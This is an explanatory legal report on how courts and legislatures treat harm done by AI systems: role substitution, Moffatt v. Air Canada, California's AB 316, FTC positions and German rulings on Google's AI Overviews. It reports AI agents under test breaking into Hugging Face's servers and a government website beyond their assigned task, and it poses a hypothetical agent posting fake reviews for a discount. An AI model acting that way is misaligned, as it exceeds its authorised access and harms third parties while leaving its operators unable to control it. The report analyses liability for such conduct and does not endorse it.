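# Does It Matter Legally That the Actor Was an AI Rather Than a Person?

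## What does it mean to ask what the law would say if a person had done it?

Most legal rules assume that whoever acts is a human being or a company. AI systems now do many things that only people used to do, such as answering customers, recommending prices, writing books, placing orders and sometimes breaking into computers. When an AI system causes harm or produces something valuable, a court has to apply rules that lawmakers wrote without software in mind. This is difficult partly because American and European law do not count AI systems as legal persons, a category that covers anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human or a company. An AI therefore cannot owe compensation or own a copyright, and a court must decide who else does, if anyone.

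Lawyers often start a case about an AI by asking how the law would treat a person who had done the same thing. In this report, "role substitution" means deciding the case on that basis.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, used this comparison before a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. The hearing, *Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026), was about AI agents, software that plans and takes actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. In July, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the episode and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his testimony that the result "would read like a criminal indictment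 containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

An older version of this question comes from competition law. In a May 2017 speech, *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night*, Ohlhausen (2017) imagined competitors who all give their confidential pricing plans to one outside vendor, whose algorithm then calculates prices for the whole market. Maureen Ohlhausen was then acting chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and shares enforcement of competition law. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect everyone's plans and tell them all what to charge, she said, then "it probably isn't ok for an algorithm to do it either".

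Although the two swaps look alike, Ohm's assumes more about the substitute. Bob replaces a vendor's program, but the executives who handed over their plans are still human and knew why they did so, so very little depends on what Bob was thinking. An indictment for hacking needs a defendant who knew that the access was unauthorized, and the word "employee" assumes there was one. Johnson reports that a human who did the same things would almost certainly face charges, but that nobody at OpenAI had told or even encouraged the agents to do them. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm also warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws. His swap is therefore good evidence that the conduct was serious, but much weaker evidence that anyone committed a crime.

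### The steps

Written out, role substitution goes like this:

1. Name the act, in words that do not already settle the case. "The chatbot lied" assumes an intention to deceive. "The chatbot gave the wrong refund policy" does not.
2. Choose a comparator, which is the kind of person who takes the AI's place: an employee, say, or an independent contractor, or an expert.
3. Apply the ordinary rule to the comparator, as if no machine had been there.
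4. Put the AI back, and see which element of the rule no longer fits.

A legal rule is a list of elements that a claimant or prosecutor has to prove, and replacing the person with an AI can affect whether several of them are met.

One question is who acted. If a clerk misinforms a customer, the clerk made the statement, but if an AI system does, there is no obvious speaker. There may be a developer who built the system and a deployer who put it to use, and each can say the other is responsible.

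Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and courts usually judge that care by what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. It is not clear what a reasonable chatbot would be, but a court can often avoid that question by looking at the conduct of the people behind the system. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that plaintiffs would probably have to show a company's negligence in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its AI, all of which are done by humans. The alternative is strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was careless. Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

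The comparison with a person is harder to make when a wrong requires a mental element, meaning that the defendant must have intended the result, known the relevant facts or recklessly ignored a risk. Such requirements are common in criminal law and in parts of copyright and free speech law. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a rule that turns on intention might leave the use of AI outside the law's reach. They place responsibility with the people behind the program. That seems right, but those people may not have had the required state of mind.

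The last element is who can hold the right to a benefit. A person who writes a novel owns the copyright in it. If a program generated the text, a court has to give the copyright to some human or company, or leave the work free for anyone to copy. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) treats this as the same problem as liability, since in both cases the law has to distribute among humans the benefits or harms of something that no human quite did.

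### Choosing the comparator

Step two looks like a formality, and Ohm and Ohlhausen both pass over it in a phrase. It can decide the case.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer with a death in the family asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply after the flight. The airline did not allow this and refused to pay.

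Suppose we compare the AI to an employee, a clerk at the airline's desk. An employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was not careless, so the customer wins if the clerk was careless.

Now make the comparator an independent contractor, someone who does a job for the airline but runs their own business and controls how they do the work. A company that hires a contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness, so the customer may have to go after the contractor. There are exceptions. The company may have chosen the contractor carelessly, or the duty may be one that the law does not let it hand to others. It may also have given the contractor authority, or the appearance of authority, to speak on its behalf. In that case the contractor was a legal agent, meaning a person with power to act for another,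 and the airline was the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. (The word is a trap. Calling a piece of software an "AI agent" describes how it works and does not make it a legal agent.)

Comparing the chatbot to a page on the airline's website gives another answer. The words on a page are the airline's own statement, with no second actor involved, so the remaining question is whether the airline took reasonable care over what it published. The tribunal took roughly this view, as Sookman (2024) recounts in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for what was there.

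The same wrong sentence from a machine can therefore make the airline liable for its worker's fault, usually not liable, or liable for its own fault, depending on whom the court compares the machine to. The comparison also changes whose conduct the court examines, which creates a problem for the employee comparison. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties* stresses that an employer answers for an employee only when the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. Software with no legal duties cannot breach one, so a court that wants to use employer liability has to pretend that the software did wrong. Balkin thought courts might reasonably do this by attributing a mental element to an algorithm, as a legal fiction that keeps the existing rules working until better ones arrive. The Institute proposes giving AI agents real duties instead, and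 objects that mapping an AI's actions onto human ones can hide significant differences between the two.

The web page comparison has the advantage of needing no such fiction. Its weakness is that nobody at the airline wrote the chatbot's answer or could have checked it before the customer read it, as someone could have done with a web page. "Reasonable care over what it published" therefore has to become something like reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising a system that composes its own sentences, and a rule about web pages gives little guidance on how much of that care is enough.

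Some people would stop comparing AI to a person. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, called AI agents "a product" and wanted the makers of recklessly designed ones held responsible, Roll Call reported. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, used the example of an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked. The owner did not intend what the tiger did next, but knew it could happen. Nelson was not sure the comparison fits the models, and called it only "a decent framework". The comparison also leaves open which standard of liability should apply. Nelson's version blames the owner for leaving the cage unlocked, which is an argument from negligence. The traditional common law rule for wild animals is stricter, and makes the keeper liable for an escaped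 tiger even if the lock was a good one.

The parties are unlikely to choose among these disinterestedly. Balkin predicted that people would often be opportunistic, taking credit for the useful things their machines made and stressing how unpredictable the machines were when something went wrong. He considered this part of the "substitution effect", a broader social habit of treating machines as substitutes for humans or animals for some purposes while remaining free to treat them as objects for others. Role substitution turns that habit into a legal method and creates the same temptation, since a company can describe its software as an independent worker in one case and as a mere tool in the next.

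Cofone (2018) proposed a framework for choosing a comparison. It places AI systems on a continuum between tools and people, and three characteristics help to place them: emergence, embodiment and social valence. The terms also appear in earlier work by Calo, where emergence is roughly behavior that nobody can fully predict, embodiment is the ability to act physically on the world, and social valence is people's tendency to respond to a machine as if it were a person. Once a system has a place on the continuum, one can look for the most similar thing that existing law already covers.

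Balkin doubted that a technology has essential qualities of this kind, and thought lawyers should look at how people use it. The refund example supports Balkin, at least in part. The same language model could answer questions under the airline's name on the airline's site, or in an app that the customer had installed and paid for. Its emergence and social valence would be much the same in both places. But the airline clerk is a plausible comparator only for the model on the airline's site. For the app, a better comparator would be a travel adviser whom the customer had hired. Cofone's characteristics do seem useful for the narrower purpose of noticing when a comparison is starting to fit poorly, since a chatbot resembles a web page less the less predictable it is.

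### What the law can do with the answer

Even when the comparator is settled and the ordinary rule gives a clear result, we still have to ask whether that result should apply to the AI. The history of the Bob test shows how easy it is to overlook this question. In 2017 Ohlhausen extended a prohibition from people to algorithms, saying that if Bob may not do something, an algorithm probably may not do it either. In 2024 *What About Bob*, by Ohlhausen (by then in private practice), Owings and Allen, gave the courts' question as "wouldn't this be fine if a human did it?" That version extends a permission instead, and the permission does not follow from the prohibition. The law may leave people free to do something because they do it slowly and on a small scale.

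The 2017 speech contains a good example. A gas station owner who buys binoculars to read the competitors' price signs breaks no law, and Ohlhausen thought software that watches prices deserved the same treatment. But the speech also granted that binoculars make it easier for rivals to fall into step on price without ever agreeing to, and that enforcers may have to weigh this when they review mergers. According to Ohlhausen and colleagues, the Justice Department and the FTC have since argued that machines are fundamentally different from employees and call for extra scrutiny. (The chapter rejects this. Its authors' law firm represents a defendant in litigation over rent-setting software, so their summary of the other side may not be the most generous one.)

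Courts and legislatures have, broadly, four responses open to them.

The same rule can apply, with the same result, when humans did everything the rule requires and used the software only as a means of doing it. Ohlhausen said it is irrelevant whether executives who agree on prices communicate by phone, text message, algorithm or Morse code. In a 2024 passage that Ohlhausen and colleagues quote, FTC staff wrote that an algorithm may not do what would be illegal for a real person. Strictly speaking, the duty to obey the law falls on the businesses that use the algorithm, not on the algorithm itself.

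They can also keep the rule but fill a gap in it by attribution, which means treating an AI's act or statement as that of a person or company. The web page answer to the refund case is an example, because no human at the airline made the false statement, but the tribunal treated it as the airline's. Attribution is fairly easy for statements and acts but much harder for states of mind. A court willing to find that the airline gave the wrong answer may still be reluctant to find that it meant to deceive when none of its staff knew about the answer.

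Lawmakers could instead make a special rule for AI. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm urged them to consider strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Role substitution is still a useful baseline here because it shows how far such a rule departs from the treatment of people. If a human employee causes an injury despite taking all reasonable care, the employer usually owes nothing. Under Ohm's proposal, a company could owe damages for the same injury if an AI agent caused it, and that difference needs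 a justification.

Some special rules have no human counterpart. A legislature can require a company to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, whereas a clerk never has to announce that they are human. A legislature can also give people rights against automated decisions, which are decisions that software makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement.

Finally, the law can refuse the substitution and treat something as a reserved act, which counts only if a human performs it. A court may admit a machine's output as evidence, but it will not swear the machine in as a witness, however accurate the output is. American copyright law likewise requires a human author, so a picture made entirely by a program gets no copyright, even if an identical picture made by a person would have qualified.

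## Can a company escape liability by saying the AI acted on its own?

Companies apparently can't escape liability this way, although very few have tried. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on this subject, reports no known case in which a defendant won by blaming an autonomous AI. The one attempt it describes is Air Canada's, in the refund case.

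A company that blames its AI is using role substitution for its own benefit by asking the court to treat the software as an outsider who acted independently. The argument has some logic, because a company can often escape liability when a stranger caused the harm.

### The airline's argument

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already traveled could still claim the bereavement rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full fare and applied for the bereavement rate on November 17. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to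 the link, and the airline did not pay the claim.

According to the tribunal's decision, Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". So the famous phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of the argument. The BBC article that the California staff quoted left out "in effect" and attributed the words to the airline.

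Air Canada's actual argument was in one way odder, because it covered human staff as well. The airline would have been no better off if a careless clerk had been in the chatbot's place.

Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, so its statement was the airline's. Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which is roughly a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and that the statement was wrong. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

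Rivers's reasoning is least developed on carelessness. Air Canada had not said what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without discussing how the airline had tested the chatbot. The airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. Those are good reasons for not blaming Moffatt, but they leave unclear what the airline should have done differently.

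Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which Rivers calculated as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fare would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in fees brought the total to $812.02. A small-claims ruling like this does not bind other courts. It has mostly served as a warning of what companies might argue when more money is at stake.

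### California and Utah remove the defense

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. The section has been in force since January 1, 2026.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers both refund chatbots and self-driving cars.

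Clause (b) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. That wording covers the company that built a model, a firm that adapted it and the airline that put it on a website. It also seems to cover a private person who merely used it.

Clause (c) preserves all other defenses, so defendants can still present evidence about causation (whether their conduct led to the harm), foreseeability (whether a reasonable person would have anticipated it), and comparative fault (how blame is divided among everyone who contributed). But the clause refers to the fault of another "person or entity", and an AI is not a legal person, so a jury presumably cannot assign the software a share of the blame.

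The distinction between (b) and (c) is less clear than it looks. In the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), staff described a hypothetical company, XYZ Corp., that sells navigation software for autonomous vehicles. To save money, XYZ skips recommended safety protocols and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the staff wrote, the pedestrian wins by showing the flaws in design or testing, whatever the AI "decided".

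Now suppose that XYZ had run every test a careful company would run, and that the software failed in a way nobody could have anticipated. XYZ still could not use the software's autonomy as a defense, but it could argue that the failure was unforeseeable and that it took reasonable care. In a negligence case it would probably win, using much of the same evidence it would have used to argue that the software acted on its own.

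AB 316 does remove a defense that XYZ could have used if it was careless. In negligence law, an independent event can sometimes break the chain between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. XYZ might have admitted that its testing was poor but argued that the software's decision to accelerate was such an event, as if a stranger had grabbed the wheel. XYZ can no longer argue this about its software, though it still could about a real stranger. AB 316 therefore gives a company less protection when its AI acts unexpectedly than when an unrelated person does. The difference mostly disappears if the AI is compared to an employee, because an employer usually cannot escape liability for careless work by saying that the employee decided how to do it.

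Supporters thought this should be obvious. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor based at the University of San Diego, compared the AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. Its *Request for Signature* (2025) reminded the governor that an AI has no liability insurance or bank account, so a victim who could sue only the AI would get nothing. The Institute also worried about delay. It said courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability law as a corner store.

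TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill could impose strict liability for any harm connected with AI. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that judges would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. The Senate later added that answer to the bill as clause (c), which ended the opposition, according to the Institute.

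AB 316 looks mostly like a restatement of existing law. It changes a result only where a court would have accepted the argument that the AI acted on its own, and the bill's supporters could not name such a court. The Concurrence staff called the bill "largely preemptive", but they were not quite consistent about the existing law. They described autonomy as a defense that courts weigh case by case, then wrote on the next page that nobody had tested it. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceded that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove, whereas the Senate Appropriations Committee thought that removing a defense might raise plaintiffs' chances and bring more lawsuits. The bill's main effect may be to shorten cases and lower their cost, since a company can no longer spend years litigating this defense.

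The Utah Legislature (2024) had earlier provided that someone who violates a consumer protection statute cannot use as a defense that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or was used to further the violation. Lawmakers re-enacted the rule in 2025, and it is now section 13-77-102 of the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code*. It covers only the statutes that the state's consumer protection division enforces, while California's covers civil claims for harm generally. Utah's rule also doesn't list the defenses that remain, though a company could presumably still show that the statement was true. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256*, passed in 2026, applied the same approach to libel and slander.

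The wording of both states' rules allows the AI to be the one that acted. Utah's lawmakers decided that a company can't escape liability by saying that software "made" a statement, though they didn't deny that software can make one.

### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, denies that AI agents act on their own. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, an interviewer brought up OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes Ferguson's reply. He promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning the idea that they "break loose" or have desires of their own. Companies had announced escapes, he said, but in many cases the audit trails would show that people had instructed the agents and the agents had complied.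 He said that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

This is doubtful as a description of the Hugging Face break-in, which by Johnson's account nobody at OpenAI had ordered. The agents went beyond their assigned task, which a hammer cannot do. Ferguson's conclusion may still hold, because a company can be at fault for running a powerful system without adequate limits, even if it never ordered the harm. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, reportedly focused in part on safety controls for agents.

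The hammer comparison also doesn't address the liability of the tool's maker. Ferguson had taken a position on that exactly two years earlier, in a case about a company called Rytr. Rytr sold a writing tool with more than 40 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews. The FTC accused it of providing the means for others to deceive consumers, and Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering the function. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the complaint did not identify a single false review that anyone had published. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would also make the makers of pencils, paper and printers liable. Ferguson argued that people who use AI to cheat should face the same punishment as if they had used "quill and parchment", but that the supplier should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the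 customer would do with the product.

Ferguson's example of such knowledge was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another company, knew that the licensee was using it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's, and did nothing.

In December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC withdrew the settlement. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception: it supplied misleading marketing material, it supplied an inherently deceptive product, or it knew or had reason to know about the customer's plans. The commissioners found none of these in the complaint. Rytr's records showed some users generating hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that those users were using the reviews unlawfully. Ben Winters of the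 Consumer Federation of America objected in the *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) that the decision "puts tech company profits over people".

Ferguson's two positions are consistent. He blames the person who uses the tool, and blames its maker only for what the maker had reason to know. But the pencil comparison was already imperfect in Rytr's case, because the FTC had alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to anything the user typed. Ferguson answered that a user can correct a first draft before publishing it. That is reasonable for a writing tool, but an AI agent may act before anyone sees a draft.

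Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap hotel, and the agent posts fake reviews to earn a discount. The customer asked for nothing unlawful. The developer did not know what this customer's agent would do, though it may know that its agents sometimes do such things. Ferguson's position leaves open whether that general knowledge counts as "reason to know", and the treatment of Rytr's records suggests that the FTC might want something more specific.

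### What the excuse would reward

After a Munich court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made an economic argument against letting companies blame the AI. Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Liability* that a company that hires people to write its summaries is liable for their errors, and that a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. If companies weren't liable when software did the same work, they would have a reason to replace people with software even where the software was worse.

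Suppose an airline pays $100,000 a year in wages for human agents and $10,000 in damages for their mistakes. Software would cost $70,000 a year, and its mistakes would do $50,000 of harm. The human agents are cheaper overall, at $110,000 against $120,000. But if the airline can avoid liability by blaming the software, its customers bear the $50,000. The airline then replaces its staff to save $40,000, even though the total cost to it and its customers rises by $10,000.

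This argument seems right, and it supports more liability than AB 316 imposes. An employer pays for a clerk's careless mistake even if it chose and trained the clerk well. If a court asks only whether the airline tested and supervised its software carefully, customers will still bear some of the $50,000, because careful companies also deploy software that makes mistakes. Part of the subsidy therefore remains even after the excuse is banned. But the argument supports only equal treatment, so it gives no reason to make a company pay for an AI's mistake if it would have owed nothing for the same mistake by a person.

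### Who pays instead

If companies can't blame the AI, one of them may have to pay, but that doesn't settle which one. TechNet objected to AB 316 on this ground, complaining that the bill put developers and users under the same liability with no guidance on dividing it. Clause (c) lets courts divide the blame but does not specify how.

Suppose the airline in the refund case had bought its chatbot from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model. If the customer sues in California, none of the three companies can defend itself by saying the AI acted on its own. But the airline can still blame the vendor for poor testing, the vendor can blame the airline for supplying an outdated policy, and both can blame the model's developer. If a court finds that all three took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails against each of them and the customer bears the loss.

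Schneier and Sanders would treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. This rule is easy to apply to Air Canada, whose chatbot answered customers on its own website. It is harder to apply to the shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI plan to build, because the deployer might be Visa, OpenAI or the customer who asked for the purchase. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want.

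Members of the Trump administration, which prefers lawsuits to new rules, also disagree about who should be liable. Ferguson blames the person who uses the tool. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". OpenAI is both creator and user when it tests its own agents, but most businesses that use AI rely on systems another company built. In the same article, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable under current law.

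Two proposals in Congress would shift more liability to developers. The bill from Hawley and Murphy would make them liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Holding the developer liable makes sense for something like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test. But if the developer were always liable, a company that had never seen Air Canada's fare policy could have to pay Moffatt's refund, even though the airline could have found the mistake by asking its own chatbot the same question.

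## Who is speaking when an AI makes a false statement?

Air Canada's chatbot misled the customer who was using it. An AI can also harm somebody who never uses it, for example by falsely telling people that a business is a scam. The business would probably sue for defamation, which is roughly a false statement to other people that damages someone's reputation.

A defamation case has to identify who spoke, because the law treats people differently depending on how they helped spread the words. A newspaper is responsible for an accusation it prints, even in a reader's letter, because its editors chose to print it and could have checked it. A newsstand is usually liable only if its owner knew, or had reason to know, what was in the paper. Lawyers call the newspaper a publisher and the newsstand an intermediary, meaning someone who passes on other people's words.

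Courts have generally treated a search engine like a librarian who is asked whether a company is honest and hands over ten press clippings. Any accusation in the clippings belongs to the people who wrote them. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, look more like a note that the librarian writes after reading the clippings, beginning "Yes, this company is known for scams". The accusation in that note is the librarian's as well as the original writers'.

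### Google in Munich

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete suggests to people who type the company's name. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying, and advised readers on how to protect themselves. A search six days later produced a similar text about surprise bills after phone calls. Both texts confused the publisher with unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

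The publisher's lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which the lawyers then used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On May 28, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and one of its subsidiaries, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

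The case depended on a German distinction between direct and indirect interference with someone's rights. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm done by somebody else and has to act only if it has failed to make reasonable checks. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers in 2018, so they had to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. But an operator becomes directly liable if it adopts other people's content as its own, which it does if a sensible average user would think it had taken responsibility for that content.

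The Munich judges held that the overviews were Google's own statements. The AI had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings and, above all, had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The judges also relied on Google's sole control of the AI's algorithms, but that reasoning would seem to make ordinary search results Google's own statements too, since Google also controls the algorithm that ranks them. The invented claims are a better reason, because they could not have come from anyone else.

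Some claims in the overviews, such as the one that customers couldn't reach the publisher by phone, may have come from customer reviews rather than being invented. Google lost on those too, because it had reworded them into statements that the reviews did not contain in that form. So the ruling seems to cover paraphrases as well as inventions.

Google argued that it should keep the protection the Federal Court of Justice had given search engines. That protection had two main justifications. People can't use the internet without search engines, and a search engine can't easily investigate what a page says because it has no contact with whoever wrote it. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI overviews. They reasoned that the links already make the internet usable without an overview, and that Google can compare an overview with the pages it cites without contacting anybody.

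They added that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages never made the false claims and Google would have to remove only the obviously unlawful ones. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, considers this the most consequential passage in the judgment.

Google also argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared Google's users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German law lets someone sue over a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overviews were complete answers with no warning that they might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The judges pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

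The court did not need to decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained twice. It did say that after a complaint Google must look into more than obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than the question of who was speaking. That seems plausible, because a company can handle complaints properly but cannot read every overview in advance.

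### Can Google have an opinion?

According to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), the court also found that AI-generated statements have no free speech protection. If that were right, Google could be sued over the statements as its own but could not defend them as its own speech.

The judges classified the AI's accusation of dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed facts with evaluation. German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact. The judges accepted that Google can in principle rely on the German constitution's guarantee of free expression, but they gave this interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express a conviction that anyone at Google had formed. They wrote that offering AI search was mainly a business activity and at most secondarily a way of taking part in public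 debate.

This discount probably didn't decide the case. The opinion rested mostly on a supposed link to other companies, which the publisher denied in a sworn statement and Google could not support. A human columnist who relied on the same false link would probably have lost too.

Google even won one point on free speech grounds. The publisher wanted to ban the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court found that claim in neither overview, and held that it could not prohibit an opinion that readers might form for themselves. (This is a little odd. A screenshot in the judgment ends with almost exactly those words, although grammatically they describe a "scheme" rather than the publisher.)

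The court has a reasonable argument for giving an AI's opinion less weight, at least when it considers the speaker's interest in being heard. Newspapers also publish for money, and companies have convictions only through the people who work for them. But if Google had paid freelancers to write the summaries, someone would have held the views in them, even if Google's managers might not have. The argument is much weaker when applied to readers. The German constitution also protects people's freedom to inform themselves from generally accessible sources, and a critical summary can help a reader whether or not anybody believes it. The real test would be a harsh AI opinion based on true facts, because on the Munich approach a company might lose a case over an opinion that a human critic would be free to publish.

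A federal judge in Florida faced the same question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. In May 2025 the judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. But the judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, an interest that gets little attention in the Munich judgment.

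### Do other German courts agree?

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the Munich decision as part of a convergence among German courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. Their decisions go in roughly the same direction, but the courts agree less than "convergence" suggests.

In the Frankfurt case, surgeons sued under competition law over a sentence in Google's AI overview on penis enlargement that seemed to describe cutting through the organ. They lost in September 2025 because the rest of the text explained that surgeons cut only the ligaments. The judges thought a false overview could break competition law in another case. Accounts differ on whether they saw the text as Google's own. *Lawsuit against Google AI*, from heise online, says they left the question open, while PPC Land says they rejected Google's argument that the overview was merely other people's information.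 Both could be true, since a court can doubt a defense without finally ruling on it.

The chatbot Grok falsely claimed on X that Campact, a German campaign organization, received government money. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against Grok's developer, xAI, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* recounts. Attribution was easier than in the Munich case because the post came from Grok's own account and did not summarize a list of search results.

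The Hamm case was about advertising. In April 2025, a chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website described the clinic's two managing doctors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had qualified as one. When a consumer association sued, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on its answers. It also said that the developer had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own material, which contained no such error.

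The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on May 12, 2026. The judges compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. The Federal Court of Justice had already treated that software as a way for the company behind it to act. Humans had chosen to run the chatbot, even though none had chosen the particular sentence. The judges also refused to treat the chatbot as a third party whose misconduct the clinic had merely failed to prevent. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) groups the ruling with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

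The judges treated the clinic's quick fix as evidence that it controlled the chatbot. The clinic had added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The judges' reasoning is somewhat unfair, because blocking a known mistake is easier than predicting it. The filter was also crude. It could block true answers, because the clinic had advertised other doctors on its staff, some of whom had since left, as qualified specialists. But patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the clinic, like Air Canada, could have caught the mistake with a simple test.

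A Berlin court reached the opposite result on June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. According to Grünecker, it rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results. It reasoned that users understand the summaries as information from other websites, and that the search company merely provides the technical framework. Vetrugno does not mention this ruling. The Berlin and Munich cases involved different laws, so both rulings could stand, but their assumptions about the ordinary user are hard to reconcile.

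In June, Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the Munich decision, "which is not yet final" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Security Management reported that Google would appeal. An appeal would end at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, because German law does not allow preliminary injunctions to be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

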